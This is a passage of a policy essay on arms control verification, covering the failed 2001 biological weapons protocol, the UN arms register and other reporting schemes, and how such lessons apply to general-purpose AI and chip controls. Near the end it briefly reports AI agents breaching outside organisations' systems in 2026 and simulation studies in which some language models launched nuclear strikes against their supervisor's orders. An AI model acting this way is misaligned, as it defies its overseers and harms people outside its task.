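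BWC members later began exchanging voluntary reports, which nobody verifies. After an expert study found that stronger measures were available, they started negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 the draft ran to 210 pages, according to CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*. It would have required states to declare relevant sites, receive visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches, under a new international organisation. The draft's supporters wanted any government considering cheating to doubt that it could keep the secret, though they did not expect inspectors to find every hidden weapon.

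### Why the protocol failed in 2001

When the final round of talks opened in July 2001, speakers for over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported using the draft protocol as the basis for an agreement (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*). On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, saying it would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

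On technical grounds, Mahley objected that the traditional approach to arms control did not suit biological weapons. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote him saying that the draft would "do little to deter those countries seeking to develop biological weapons". He had a good case that visits could not prove a country innocent, since a cheat could clean its equipment before inspectors arrived. But this doesn't show that visits would be worse than none, because even a moderate risk of exposure can deter a government that expects little benefit from cheating.

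The commercial objection also had merit, because biotechnology companies depended on recent research that a competitor could copy. American firms lobbied hard against inspections. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that other delegations thought the flawed draft struck a reasonable balance between detecting violations and protecting secrets. The draft's supporters included European countries with large drug companies, so having a valuable industry did not by itself make inspection unacceptable to a country.

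The American government had military secrets to protect as well. In September 2001, press reports revealed that it had built a copy of a Soviet bomblet and assembled a small germ-production plant from commercial parts. Officials described both projects as defensive research, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

Politics also influenced the American decision. The Clinton administration had backed the negotiations, but the new Bush administration distrusted arms control treaties and had fought to weaken the UN's small arms programme days before rejecting the protocol. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the United States rejected any legally binding protocol, so better protection for companies would not have won its support. James Leonard, a former American negotiator, disagreed with this policy, telling a congressional hearing reported in *The Biological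 Weapons Convention* (2001) that completing the imperfect protocol would improve American security.

Fifty states backed the draft, but their support was probably weaker than it appeared. The Acronym Institute reports suspicions that some delegations endorsed it to "score cheap points" because they expected the United States to refuse it. Some developing countries also wanted looser export controls in return for a protocol, and Western governments might not have agreed to that.

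The technical difficulties were serious, but they do not explain why the United States opposed any binding protocol when nearly every other negotiating state was willing to continue. Those states considered going ahead without the United States but decided against it. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, the chairman, Tibor Tóth, saw little sense in a protocol that did not cover one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the chairman suspended the meeting for almost a year.

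### The working group in late 2026

BWC members returned to verification in earnest only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to the UN's *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026). The group works by consensus and must report to a review conference in 2027.

According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report by the end of the session of 17–21 August 2026. This is weak evidence that they were close to a deal, because the figure measures only the amount of text, and any state can withdraw its agreement if the rest of the report fails. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at recent sessions.

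Delegates also disagree about trade in biological materials and equipment. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, some states want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. This resembles one of the disputes of 2001.

The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. Even if the session succeeds, the BWC will not get inspectors straight away. The draft would create one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, and a further working group would discuss verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events also reports that some delegates have privately asked whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who wrote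 the report, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans only the use of biological weapons.

### Does the coding follow the outcome?

Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons in the niche group and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. Yet their appendix gives the two technologies identical scores, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. On those scores alone, chemical and biological weapons belong in the same group.

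In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe separate the chemical and biotechnology cases by whether military or commercial concerns mattered more when governments negotiated. They conclude that the chemical industry's objections were manageable, so they classify that case by its low military score. They find that commercial objections were stronger for biotechnology, so they classify it by its high civilian score. But the theory is supposed to predict, among other things, whether industry's objections could be overcome. The coding of these two cases therefore depends on the outcome, so they are not independent evidence for the theory.

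Without them, the dead zone still has four episodes and no agreements, but the nuclear treaty becomes the only one in the indistinguishable and niche group with inspectors. The claim that intrusive inspection is acceptable when a technology is niche then depends on that one treaty, which exempts the states with the weapons from inspection.

The explanation for the difference may still be right. The chemical industry was mature and heavily regulated, while biotechnology was young and had many new secrets. Researchers could measure these differences before any talks began, for example by counting earlier government inspections or adding up research spending. The comparison would be much better evidence if people who did not know the outcomes had scored the two industries on such measures and still found them different.

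The theory also fits poorly with the date of the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe treat biotechnology as highly integrated from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But in their appendix they say that genetic engineering was the development that mattered, and it became practical in 1973. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. States signed the convention in 1972, before this industry existed. Soviet secrecy and American indifference to biological weapons explain its lack of inspections better than commercial secrets do. The theory is a closer fit for the failure to agree on a verification protocol in 2001.

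Its prediction for niche technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart is also hard to disprove, because the appendix counts three different results as strong support: a chemical treaty with inspectors, a ban on using biological weapons with no inspectors, and the failure to reach an agreement on rockets in the 1960s.

The 29 episodes also include limits that victors forced on defeated states. Vaynman and Volpe treat three of these, on airships, railway guns and torpedoes, as neutral, so the three add to the count without adding support. Defeat can make a state accept inspections it would otherwise refuse. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to watch some 7,000 German factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. The firm Rheinmetall still produced artillery under cover of railway work. Iraq had to admit biological inspectors after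 1991 and hid most of its programme from them for four years. A state that has no choice can therefore be made to grant the access that states refused in 2001, but both cases support Mahley's doubt about how much inspectors would find.

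## Agreements that require only transparency

States that cannot agree to limit a weapon or to admit inspectors can still set up a transparency-only regime, in which they publish figures about the weapon but accept no limits on it.

Suppose a state owns 900 tanks. A limit of 500 would force it to scrap 400, while a reporting rule would only require it to disclose that it has 900. If it reported 500, it would break the rule, but other states could not prove this without verification, such as visits to its tank depots. Agreements combine limits, reporting and verification in different ways. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no system for verifying the ban. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on exchanging military information, provides for inspections but limits little except how often states may hold very large exercises.

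### What disclosure is supposed to achieve

According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, openness about weapons can give early warning of a build-up, reduce tension between states and encourage restraint in buying and making arms. Early warning helps if other governments act on it before a war starts. Openness can also reassure governments that would otherwise overestimate a rival's purchases. A government that suspects its rival of buying 300 tanks may order 300 itself, but it can order fewer if it believes the rival's published figure of 100.

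Publication also lets legislators and journalists question particular sales. Erickson found that exporters held back mainly when a sale might cause a scandal at home, which suggests that such questioning can matter. Finally, a reporting scheme can supply the agreed definitions and starting figures that negotiators will need if they later want a limit.

A report of 100 new tanks can reassure a neighbour that feared 300 and alarm one that expected 20. Disclosure therefore leads to restraint only if the buyer wants to avoid causing alarm and can manage with fewer weapons. A government that wants to intimidate its neighbours may be glad to report its purchases.

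### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

Iraq bought large numbers of foreign weapons in the 1980s. After it invaded Kuwait in 1990, many governments concluded that published figures on the arms trade might have exposed the build-up in time. European governments and Japan proposed a register of this trade, and the UN General Assembly created one on 9 December 1991 with no votes against. States began reporting in 1993, starting with their trade in 1992.

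The five permanent members of the Security Council, which had all armed Iraq, also held talks on restraining their arms sales to the Middle East. China left in 1992 after the United States agreed to sell fighter aircraft to Taiwan, and the talks ended. The Register required much less of the same governments, which probably helped it survive.

Lack of information was only part of the problem with Iraq. The main suppliers knew what they had sold, and they kept selling during Iraq's war with Iran largely because they did not want Iraq to lose. Smaller neighbours and the public could have learned more from a register, but the governments best placed to stop the build-up already had many of the figures.

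The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms asks every UN member to report by 31 May how many weapons it exported and imported in the previous calendar year, and the countries involved. Reporting is voluntary. The seven categories are battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. The aircraft and helicopter categories include armed drones. Wezeman explains in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (2019) that the UN chose weapons it deemed "indispensable to offensive operations".

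Since 2017 the UN has also asked states for figures on small arms. States may add their weapons holdings and their purchases from domestic producers, but few do. Of the 69 reports in UNODA's detailed count for 2024, 56 included small arms, 15 gave background information on holdings and only 5 covered purchases from domestic producers. The Register reveals more about importers than about states that arm themselves. Importing states complained of the same imbalance in an earlier scheme in 1925.

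### Comparing an exporter's report with an importer's

Each transfer should appear in the Register twice, once in the seller's report and once in the buyer's. UNODA calls this a "built-in verification mechanism" in *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022, GunPolicy.org literature library). The check works only if both states report, and it misses any transfer that both leave out.

One of Wezeman's examples shows how a comparison works. In its report for 2017, Australia said it had imported missiles or launchers from the United States but entered the number as "Not declared". The American report recorded four items sent to Australia. Anyone who reads both reports learns the number that Australia withheld, with three qualifications:

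- The category combines missiles with launchers, and four launchers could mean a much larger purchase than four missiles.
- The United States does not report weapons it has leased or lent, because it still owns them, so Australia may have received more.
- The two governments may count a shipment on different dates and so put it in different years.

Wezeman suggests that states are secretive about missiles because missiles are ammunition, and ammunition stocks often reveal more about a state's ability to fight than the number of its tanks or aircraft. Even Britain and Japan, which he ranks among the most transparent countries, withheld details of their missile stocks for national security reasons.

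Most reports cannot be compared this way. The 29 states that reported exports for 2017 made 306 entries, each recording a transfer to one country. Wezeman found that only 81 of these should have had a counterpart in an importer's report, and only 20 did. He counted numbers within 25 per cent of each other as a match, which is reasonable but can hide real differences. For example, an exporter might sell 30 armoured vehicles, 8 of which arrive in the new year, and lease another 10 to the same customer. The exporter would report 30, and the importer would report 32, counting the 22 that arrived in time and the 10 leased ones. These totals would count as a match even though the two states had counted different vehicles.

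Some large deliveries do not appear in any country's report. Russia delivered up to 15 combat aircraft and up to 15 attack helicopters to Egypt in 2017, according to Russian media, the manufacturer and the Russian president's office. Russia left them out of its report, and Egypt did not file one.

### Who reports

Reporting peaked for trade in 2001. The table uses Wezeman's counts up to 2017 and UNODA's for later years, and lists them by the year the trade took place.

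| Year of trade | States reporting | Share of UN members (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 124 | about 65 |
| 2013 | 62 | 32 |
| 2014 | 56 | 29 |
| 2015 | 55 | 28 |
| 2016 | 45 | 23 |
| 2017 | 48 | 25 |
| 2022 | 74 | 38 |
| 2023 | 71 | 37 |
| 2024 | 75 | 39 |

The last two figures come from UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026). UNODA's yearbook gives both 65 and 69 for the year where the note gives 71, probably because some reports arrive late. By late August 2026, about 72 states had reported their 2025 trade.

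The states that kept reporting were mostly large exporters or European. Of the ten largest exporters, all but Israel reported for 2017, compared with only three of the ten largest importers. Three-quarters of the reports came from Europe, while the Middle East and Africa each produced one report. European governments have an extra reason to take part, because members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have shared their Register reports with one another since 1997. SIPRI describes the OSCE as particularly active in encouraging its members to report.

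Participation in the UN Register of Conventional Arms has been low "for reasons that are not well understood" (SIPRI 2024). Some governments had political objections. China stopped reporting for about a decade from the late 1990s because the United States listed its arms sales to Taiwan. Arab governments have objected that the Register leaves out weapons of mass destruction, and therefore Israel's nuclear arsenal.

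These objections cannot explain most of the missing reports. Exporters named 86 countries as customers in 2017, so about a hundred UN members may have imported nothing in the seven categories. These states could have filed a "nil" report, which takes little work and reveals no secrets, but only 48 states filed any report at all. Another 18 reported under the Arms Trade Treaty but not to the Register, although both require almost the same data. Many governments therefore seem to have failed to report out of neglect rather than fear.

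Research in South East Asia by Wezeman, George and Wezeman supports this. Officials there faced short deadlines, staff turnover and too little training. They did not think the Register's focus on importers damaged its wider purpose, which suggests that the 1925 complaint matters less to some importers today.

UNODA has tried to reduce the paperwork. A state that expects no trade can file one nil report for three years, and Arms Trade Treaty members can tick a box to send their treaty report to the Register as well. Members did this with 31 of the 80 treaty reports for 2021 and 41 of the 70 for 2025, and UNODA credits the option with part of the recent recovery in reporting. The Register is voluntary, but it now relies heavily on reports that the treaty makes compulsory. These may account for more than half of the reports it received for 2025.

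### Four other reporting schemes

| Scheme | What states disclose | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| UN military spending reports (1980) | Yearly military spending | 81 states for 2001, 62 for 2022; 57 filed in 2024 |
| BWC confidence-building returns (1987) | Laboratories, defence research, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants | 17 states in 1987, 105 in 2023, 113 in 2024 |
| Hague Code of Conduct (2002) | Missile and space-rocket programmes, and launches in advance | About 145 subscribers, whose yearly declarations are confidential |
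| Vienna Document (1990, revised 2011) | Forces, major equipment, large exercises | Covers the 57 OSCE states |

Reporting on military spending has followed a pattern similar to the Register's. According to SIPRI, between 30 and 46 states reported each year in the five years before 2023, and 36 of the 62 that reported for 2022 were European. No African state reported in 2024. Governments can choose how much to reveal. Of the 57 reports filed in 2024, 23 used the standard form, 26 used a simplified one, four gave only a total, and four declared no spending.

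BWC returns have risen instead, to a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). That is about 60 per cent of the treaty's members. Most of them have no weapons programme to hide, and much of what they report concerns public health. However, a high filing rate does not mean the returns are honest. The Soviet Union filed them from the start while concealing its weapons programme.

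The Hague Code covers both ballistic missiles and rockets that launch satellites. *About the Hague Code of Conduct* argues that this makes the code increasingly relevant to South East Asian countries with plans for space. A neighbour told about a satellite launch in advance is less likely to mistake it for a missile test. But China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not subscribed, so the code leaves out several of the missile programmes that worry other states most.

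### Why rivals choose light or intensive monitoring

Reports cost less than inspections and give away fewer secrets, yet rivals sometimes insist on inspectors. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) offers an explanation, drawing on a dataset of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that rivals are more likely to reach an agreement after political change in one of them, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes the other less sure what to expect. The kind of monitoring they choose depends on what they believed before the change.

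A state that trusts its rival to hold back does not need a written agreement, but if it starts to have doubts, it may hedge by asking for a formal one with some reporting. A state convinced that its rival will cheat has no reason to sign anything. If it becomes less certain, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring.

Invented payoffs can illustrate this. A state gains 10 if both sides hold back informally and loses 20 if its rival cheats unnoticed. Under an agreement with light reporting, the gain falls to 8 and the loss to 10, because reporting is a burden but gives some warning. With intensive inspections, the state gains only 4, because the rival's inspectors learn some of its secrets, but it loses only 2 if the rival cheats. Continuing the arms race is worth 0.

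| Chance that the rival would cheat (%) | Informal restraint | Light reporting | Intensive inspection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 | Informal restraint |
| 30 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | Light reporting |
| 60 | −8.0 | −2.8 | 0.4 | Intensive inspection |
| 90 | −17.0 | −8.2 | −1.4 | No agreement |

If a trusting state comes to think the chance that its rival will cheat is 30 per cent rather than 10, it moves from informal restraint to light reporting. A suspicious state that lowers its estimate from 90 to 60 per cent moves from an arms race to an inspected agreement, even though it still thinks the rival will probably cheat.

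Vaynman supports the theory with statistical analysis and case studies of the superpowers, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt. Her opening example is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan and his advisers met to discuss how much verification to demand. The advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had been trying to judge how far the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 elections had weakened Reagan. Three months after the meeting, the two governments signed the treaty, which included intensive inspections.

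Another explanation for the INF treaty is that better information had shown American officials that Gorbachev wanted an agreement. Vaynman replies that governments usually have poor information about changes in what an adversary wants at the time they happen. The argument in Miami supports her, since Reagan's advisers still disagreed late in the negotiations. She has less evidence on the Soviet side, where she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce.

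An agreement between India and Pakistan illustrates hedging. In 1985 their leaders informally promised not to attack each other's nuclear plants. Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, died in 1988, and Benazir Bhutto took office that December. The same month, the two governments put the promise in writing and agreed to exchange lists of the plants each year, but they did not provide for inspections.

Leaders change often, so some agreements will follow a change by chance. If the theory is right, agreements should be more common after a change of leader than in other years. The theory also explains why an agreement has a given level of monitoring better than it explains why an agreement sets no limit, because a lightly monitored agreement can still forbid something, as the Indian–Pakistani one does.

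The BWC returns fit Vaynman's theory less well. Members agreed to exchange them in 1986, when Western governments already suspected Soviet cheating and Gorbachev had been in power for about a year and a half. The theory predicts intensive inspections in these conditions, but members agreed only to reports that nobody checks. A better explanation is that laboratories are difficult to inspect and inspectors might learn secrets there.

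The UN Register's timing fits the theory, since the General Assembly created it the day after the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the Soviet Union dissolved. But its sponsors were responding mainly to Iraq, and a scheme open to every UN member does not depend on what any two rivals think of each other.

### Whether reporting changed what states did

The Register is too slow to give much early warning. If a state takes delivery of tanks in January 2025, its report is not due until 31 May 2026, up to 17 months later. Under the Vienna Document, by contrast, a participating state can ask another to explain unusual military activity and should get an answer within 48 hours. Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022, when Russian forces were massing near its border, and said Russia had not replied.

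SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and regulation of new weapon technologies* (2023) concludes that the Vienna Document helped draw critical attention to the Russian build-up but could not prevent the invasion of Ukraine. Other governments also had their own intelligence about the Russian forces. Warning can help a country prepare or find allies, but it does little to restrain a government that has decided to attack.

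There is also little sign that reporting has made states buy fewer weapons. Military spending rose by 37 per cent in the decade to 2024, and the volume of arms transfers barely changed between 2015–19 and 2020–24, according to SIPRI figures in UNODA's yearbook. These totals cannot show what states would have bought without the schemes. SIPRI finds it hard to tell whether the Hague Code has slowed the spread of missiles, though states continued to give notice of launches after Russia invaded Ukraine.

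Defenders of the Register reply that it still covers most of the trade because most large exporters report, even when importers do not. UNODA estimates that it covers about 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume. Wezeman considers this plausible, since the nine large exporters that reported for 2017 accounted for 86 per cent of major arms exports in 2013–17. But an exporter can file a report and still leave out deliveries, as Russia did with the aircraft for Egypt. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a better measure of exporters' participation than of how many weapons they record.

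The Register's defenders have a stronger case on public information. France's report for 2017 listed more than 600 armoured vehicles sent to nine countries and gave numbers that no other source had published. China and Russia, which publish little about their arms sales, have also revealed some transfers through the Register. Even when journalists or researchers already know of a sale, an official report makes it harder for the government to deny. Campaigners can use this information to criticise arms sales, but it is less useful where governments tolerate little criticism.

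### From reporting to limits

None of these schemes has itself grown into a limit on weapons. The UN expected the Register to develop into a system for reporting all offensive arms, including those that states make for themselves, but SIPRI finds that this has largely stalled. In December 2025 the General Assembly again called on states to report their holdings and domestic purchases, but kept this reporting voluntary. Two months earlier, one delegation told the Assembly's disarmament committee that it valued the Register but was "skeptical" about widening its scope, according to a machine-generated UN transcript. The delegation complained that some countries had used the Register for other purposes, such as defining arms embargoes.

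The Register provided some groundwork for the Arms Trade Treaty, whose members must apply its rules at least to weapons in the Register's seven categories. But that treaty restricts transfers, not holdings. The CFE Treaty, which did cap holdings, was signed in 1990, a year before the Register was created, and the Register's first five categories closely follow the five kinds of weapon it covered.

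Europe has the best example of reporting that came before a limit. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American governments agreed to notify one another of large military exercises. They added compulsory inspections in 1986, which gave their armed forces some practice receiving foreign officers before the CFE Treaty introduced ceilings. But separate talks on cutting forces in central Europe ran from 1973 to 1989 without result. Negotiators agreed on ceilings only after Gorbachev accepted that the Soviet side, which had more tanks, would have to give up more of them.

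## Which factors apply to general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI consists of models that can do many tasks, both civilian and military. A developer trains a model by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, then runs copies of it to answer users' requests. Both steps need the chips' computing power, known as compute. An agreement on AI could restrict the sale of chips, the size of training runs, what models can do, or how armed forces use them. The factors that shaped weapons control affect these four options to different degrees.

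### Sovereignty and the wish for independence

Governments defend arms purchases as part of the right to self-defence, but they make a broader claim about AI because it matters to their economies as well as their armed forces. When the United States tightened its controls on AI chips in November 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would safeguard "national sovereignty, security, and development interests", according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Russian president Vladimir Putin expects whichever country leads in AI to dominate the world order. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that Putin has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear weapons effort.

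China is trying to end its dependence on American chips. American officials approved sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to ten Chinese companies. But Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing seems willing to accept less compute and slower AI development for now to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

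American chip rules also revive a dispute from the 1925 arms-traffic conference, whose legal committee held that nobody should tell a state what to do with weapons it had imported. A rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 comes close to telling states what to do with imported chips, because it restricts sales to foreign data centres that would let Chinese companies use the chips remotely. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

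An AI agreement would be easier to enforce against states that depend on foreign chips, because suppliers could cut off a state that broke it. A state that makes its own chips would not face that threat. Sovereignty is therefore a factor for AI too, in a broader form than for weapons, and its effect will grow if more states succeed in building their own chips and models.

### Export interests and American chip controls

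The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

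Financial Express reports that Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers for domestic use. Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and Chinese buyers had to have screening procedures. The American government also charged a 25 per cent tariff on chips that passed through the United States.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

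The main commercial argument for selling chips to China is that refusing to sell them helps Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American companies out of China could benefit their competitors there. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

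This argument depends on how much refusing to sell chips to China would reduce later American sales. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose chip sales earn the United States 10 but do 12 units of harm by strengthening its main rival, a net loss of 2. Refusing to sell avoids this loss but encourages China to make competing chips sooner. If that costs American companies 5 in later sales, selling is better, and if it costs them 1, refusing is better. But if China will develop its own chips whatever the United States does, American companies lose the same later sales either way, and refusing is better by 2. Beijing's import restrictions suggest that this is now the case, which weakens Huang's argument.

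Advanced chips therefore resemble nuclear plants more than rifles, because the most important restricted customer is also the seller's main rival. Sellers also lose little revenue by restricting sales while demand exceeds supply. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. According to The Vanguard USA, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. She had an interest in reassuring investors, but it is easier for a company to give up one buyer when many others are waiting.

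Commercial pressure can still weaken the controls from inside the government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years. China can also retaliate. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

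The controls on sales to China are American rules, which Washington can change alone. The Wassenaar Arrangement would be an obvious place to agree multilateral controls, but it works by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia has used its membership to impede updates to the control lists, so other members have adopted controls outside the arrangement. Export interests also apply to AI, but they are weaker than in most of the arms trade because the seller and buyer are security rivals.

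### Two leading states, and companies that hold the technology

The United States and China lead in AI. McNamara places the European Union behind them and Russia further back. Chip supply is also concentrated, with Nvidia as the leading supplier. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover most of the most powerful models without the consent of every member of the CCW.

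This concentration may not last. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that the number of developers will grow because many organisations can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs, and the cost is falling. Most companies and universities still cannot afford that sum, so a small group may keep a narrow lead over many other developers.

As with nuclear weapons, the leading states can write rules that mainly restrict others. The chip rule of 16 November, for example, exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Leading states may also expect a privileged place in any new institution. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board go to states with advanced nuclear technology. They suggest that an AI body could likewise give leading states permanent seats or extra powers.

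A state that is ahead in AI may not want an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that if a large lead could bring a lasting advantage, the trailing state would welcome advance warning of its rival's progress, but the leader would have little reason to give it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to reason this way in November 2026, when he said American developers needed to keep their lead.

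The largest difference from nuclear weapons is that private companies, not governments, build the leading AI models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that companies competing for first place may undervalue national interests. Chemical companies also had to accept inspectors in their plants, but they made ingredients for weapons, and the arsenals belonged to states. An AI company may own the most capable system in its country. The government would have to pass laws before it could promise another state anything about that system, and the company could lobby against those laws.

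Governments have not lost control of these companies, as the chip rules show. The nuclear industry also offers a precedent for sharing the burden of inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the nuclear-weapon states volunteered to accept inspections of their own commercial plants because other states worried that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. The United States and China could similarly offer to accept inspections of their data centres. The dual role of rule-maker and producer therefore carries over to general-purpose AI, but governments now share the producer's role with companies.

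### Models that earn money and serve armed forces

The same AI model can write software for a bank and sort intelligence reports for an army. If the model's abilities were limited, its developer would therefore lose civilian customers as well as military ones. By contrast, the chemical industry kept its ordinary business when armies gave up gas.

Weapons manufacturers have partnered with leading AI developers to build military applications, according to Fujimoto and Benz. They describe an American programme, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that connects sensors and commanders across the armed forces. AI sorts and analyses the incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. During the Cold War, American military research often led the way and civilian industry adapted the results. McNamara says the American armed forces now rely much more on civilian innovation, so slowing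 commercial AI would also slow military AI.

Usefulness is the factor that applies most strongly to general-purpose AI. In this respect AI is more like motor vehicles, which no agreement has limited, than like any banned weapon. But some uses of AI are worth much less to armed forces than others, and governments can give those up with little military loss.

When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the two agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent said this meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI. That probably made it acceptable to both leaders, since neither had to give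 up a model, a chip or a weapon. The word "major" could also exclude an attack by a single drone. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

### Stigma after the breaches of 2026

McNamara suggests that a global treaty could attach a stigma to especially dangerous uses of AI, as the NPT helped do for nuclear weapons. He sees two obstacles. AI is easier to copy than a nuclear weapon, and it has so many uses that governments would struggle to agree on which to condemn. Dasdan adds that leading in AI brings a country prestige.

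In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers) breached the systems of outside organisations. Until then, this danger had been mostly hypothetical. Governments have since promised more cooperation on safety. In September the United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The timing alone does not show that the breaches caused either step.

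Neither government has treated advanced AI as disgraceful. Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and concluded that the best defence was for American developers to stay ahead. States accused of using gas usually deny it, but states that lead in AI advertise their lead. The breaches also lacked the kind of victims who helped to win the landmine ban. Campaigners could bring people injured by mines to the negotiations, but a break-in at a company's computer system leaves little for the public to see.

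Experiments with simulated wars might help stigmatize one use of AI, the control of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe a study in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most chose violence or nuclear weapons on rare occasions. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. But models may not behave the same way in a real command system as in a simulated crisis.

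The breaches may influence policy more as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme did in 1991. Baker notes that Iraq had worked on a bomb in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and credits the shock of discovering this with the stronger inspections that followed. Governments could agree to these without finding nuclear technology disgraceful, because the failure had shown them a gap. However, the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had powers it had not been using. No comparable body exists for AI, so governments would have less to build on after a shock. Stigma has so far not carried over to general-purpose AI, although it could still attach to particular uses.

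### The argument that limits on AI cannot work

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in their "dead zone", where verifying a limit would require inspections that reveal too much. Any sign that an AI system is military would probably be hidden in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. States would probably refuse, because the same technology will support many of their other weapons and commercial products.

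Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" even after governments understand AI's effects better. They suggest rules on behaviour instead, because other states can observe what an action does without inspecting the technology behind it. However, states can then respond only after the damage. The agreement in Shenzhen is a rule on behaviour, but other states cannot verify it by observation alone, because a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered the launch.

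One objection to their forecast is that AI lies outside the cases they tested. Their data leave out supporting technologies such as microprocessors, and they call AI "an enabling technology for numerous other capabilities". The forecast therefore applies a pattern found among weapons to something they would probably have excluded. It may still prove right, because an inspector in a data centre could learn too much, but their evidence does not justify the word "insurmountable".

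Inspectors also may not need to examine AI models. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium rather than finished bombs, and AI inspectors might track advanced chips in the same way.

### Chips as a point of control

A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity. Baker examines how states could use the chips to verify an agreement. Each advanced chip would contain a mechanism such as an activity log that reveals tampering. Inspectors would confirm that the chips were where the owner said and that nobody had tampered with them. The logs would then help show whether training runs had followed the rules, ideally without revealing the model or its data.

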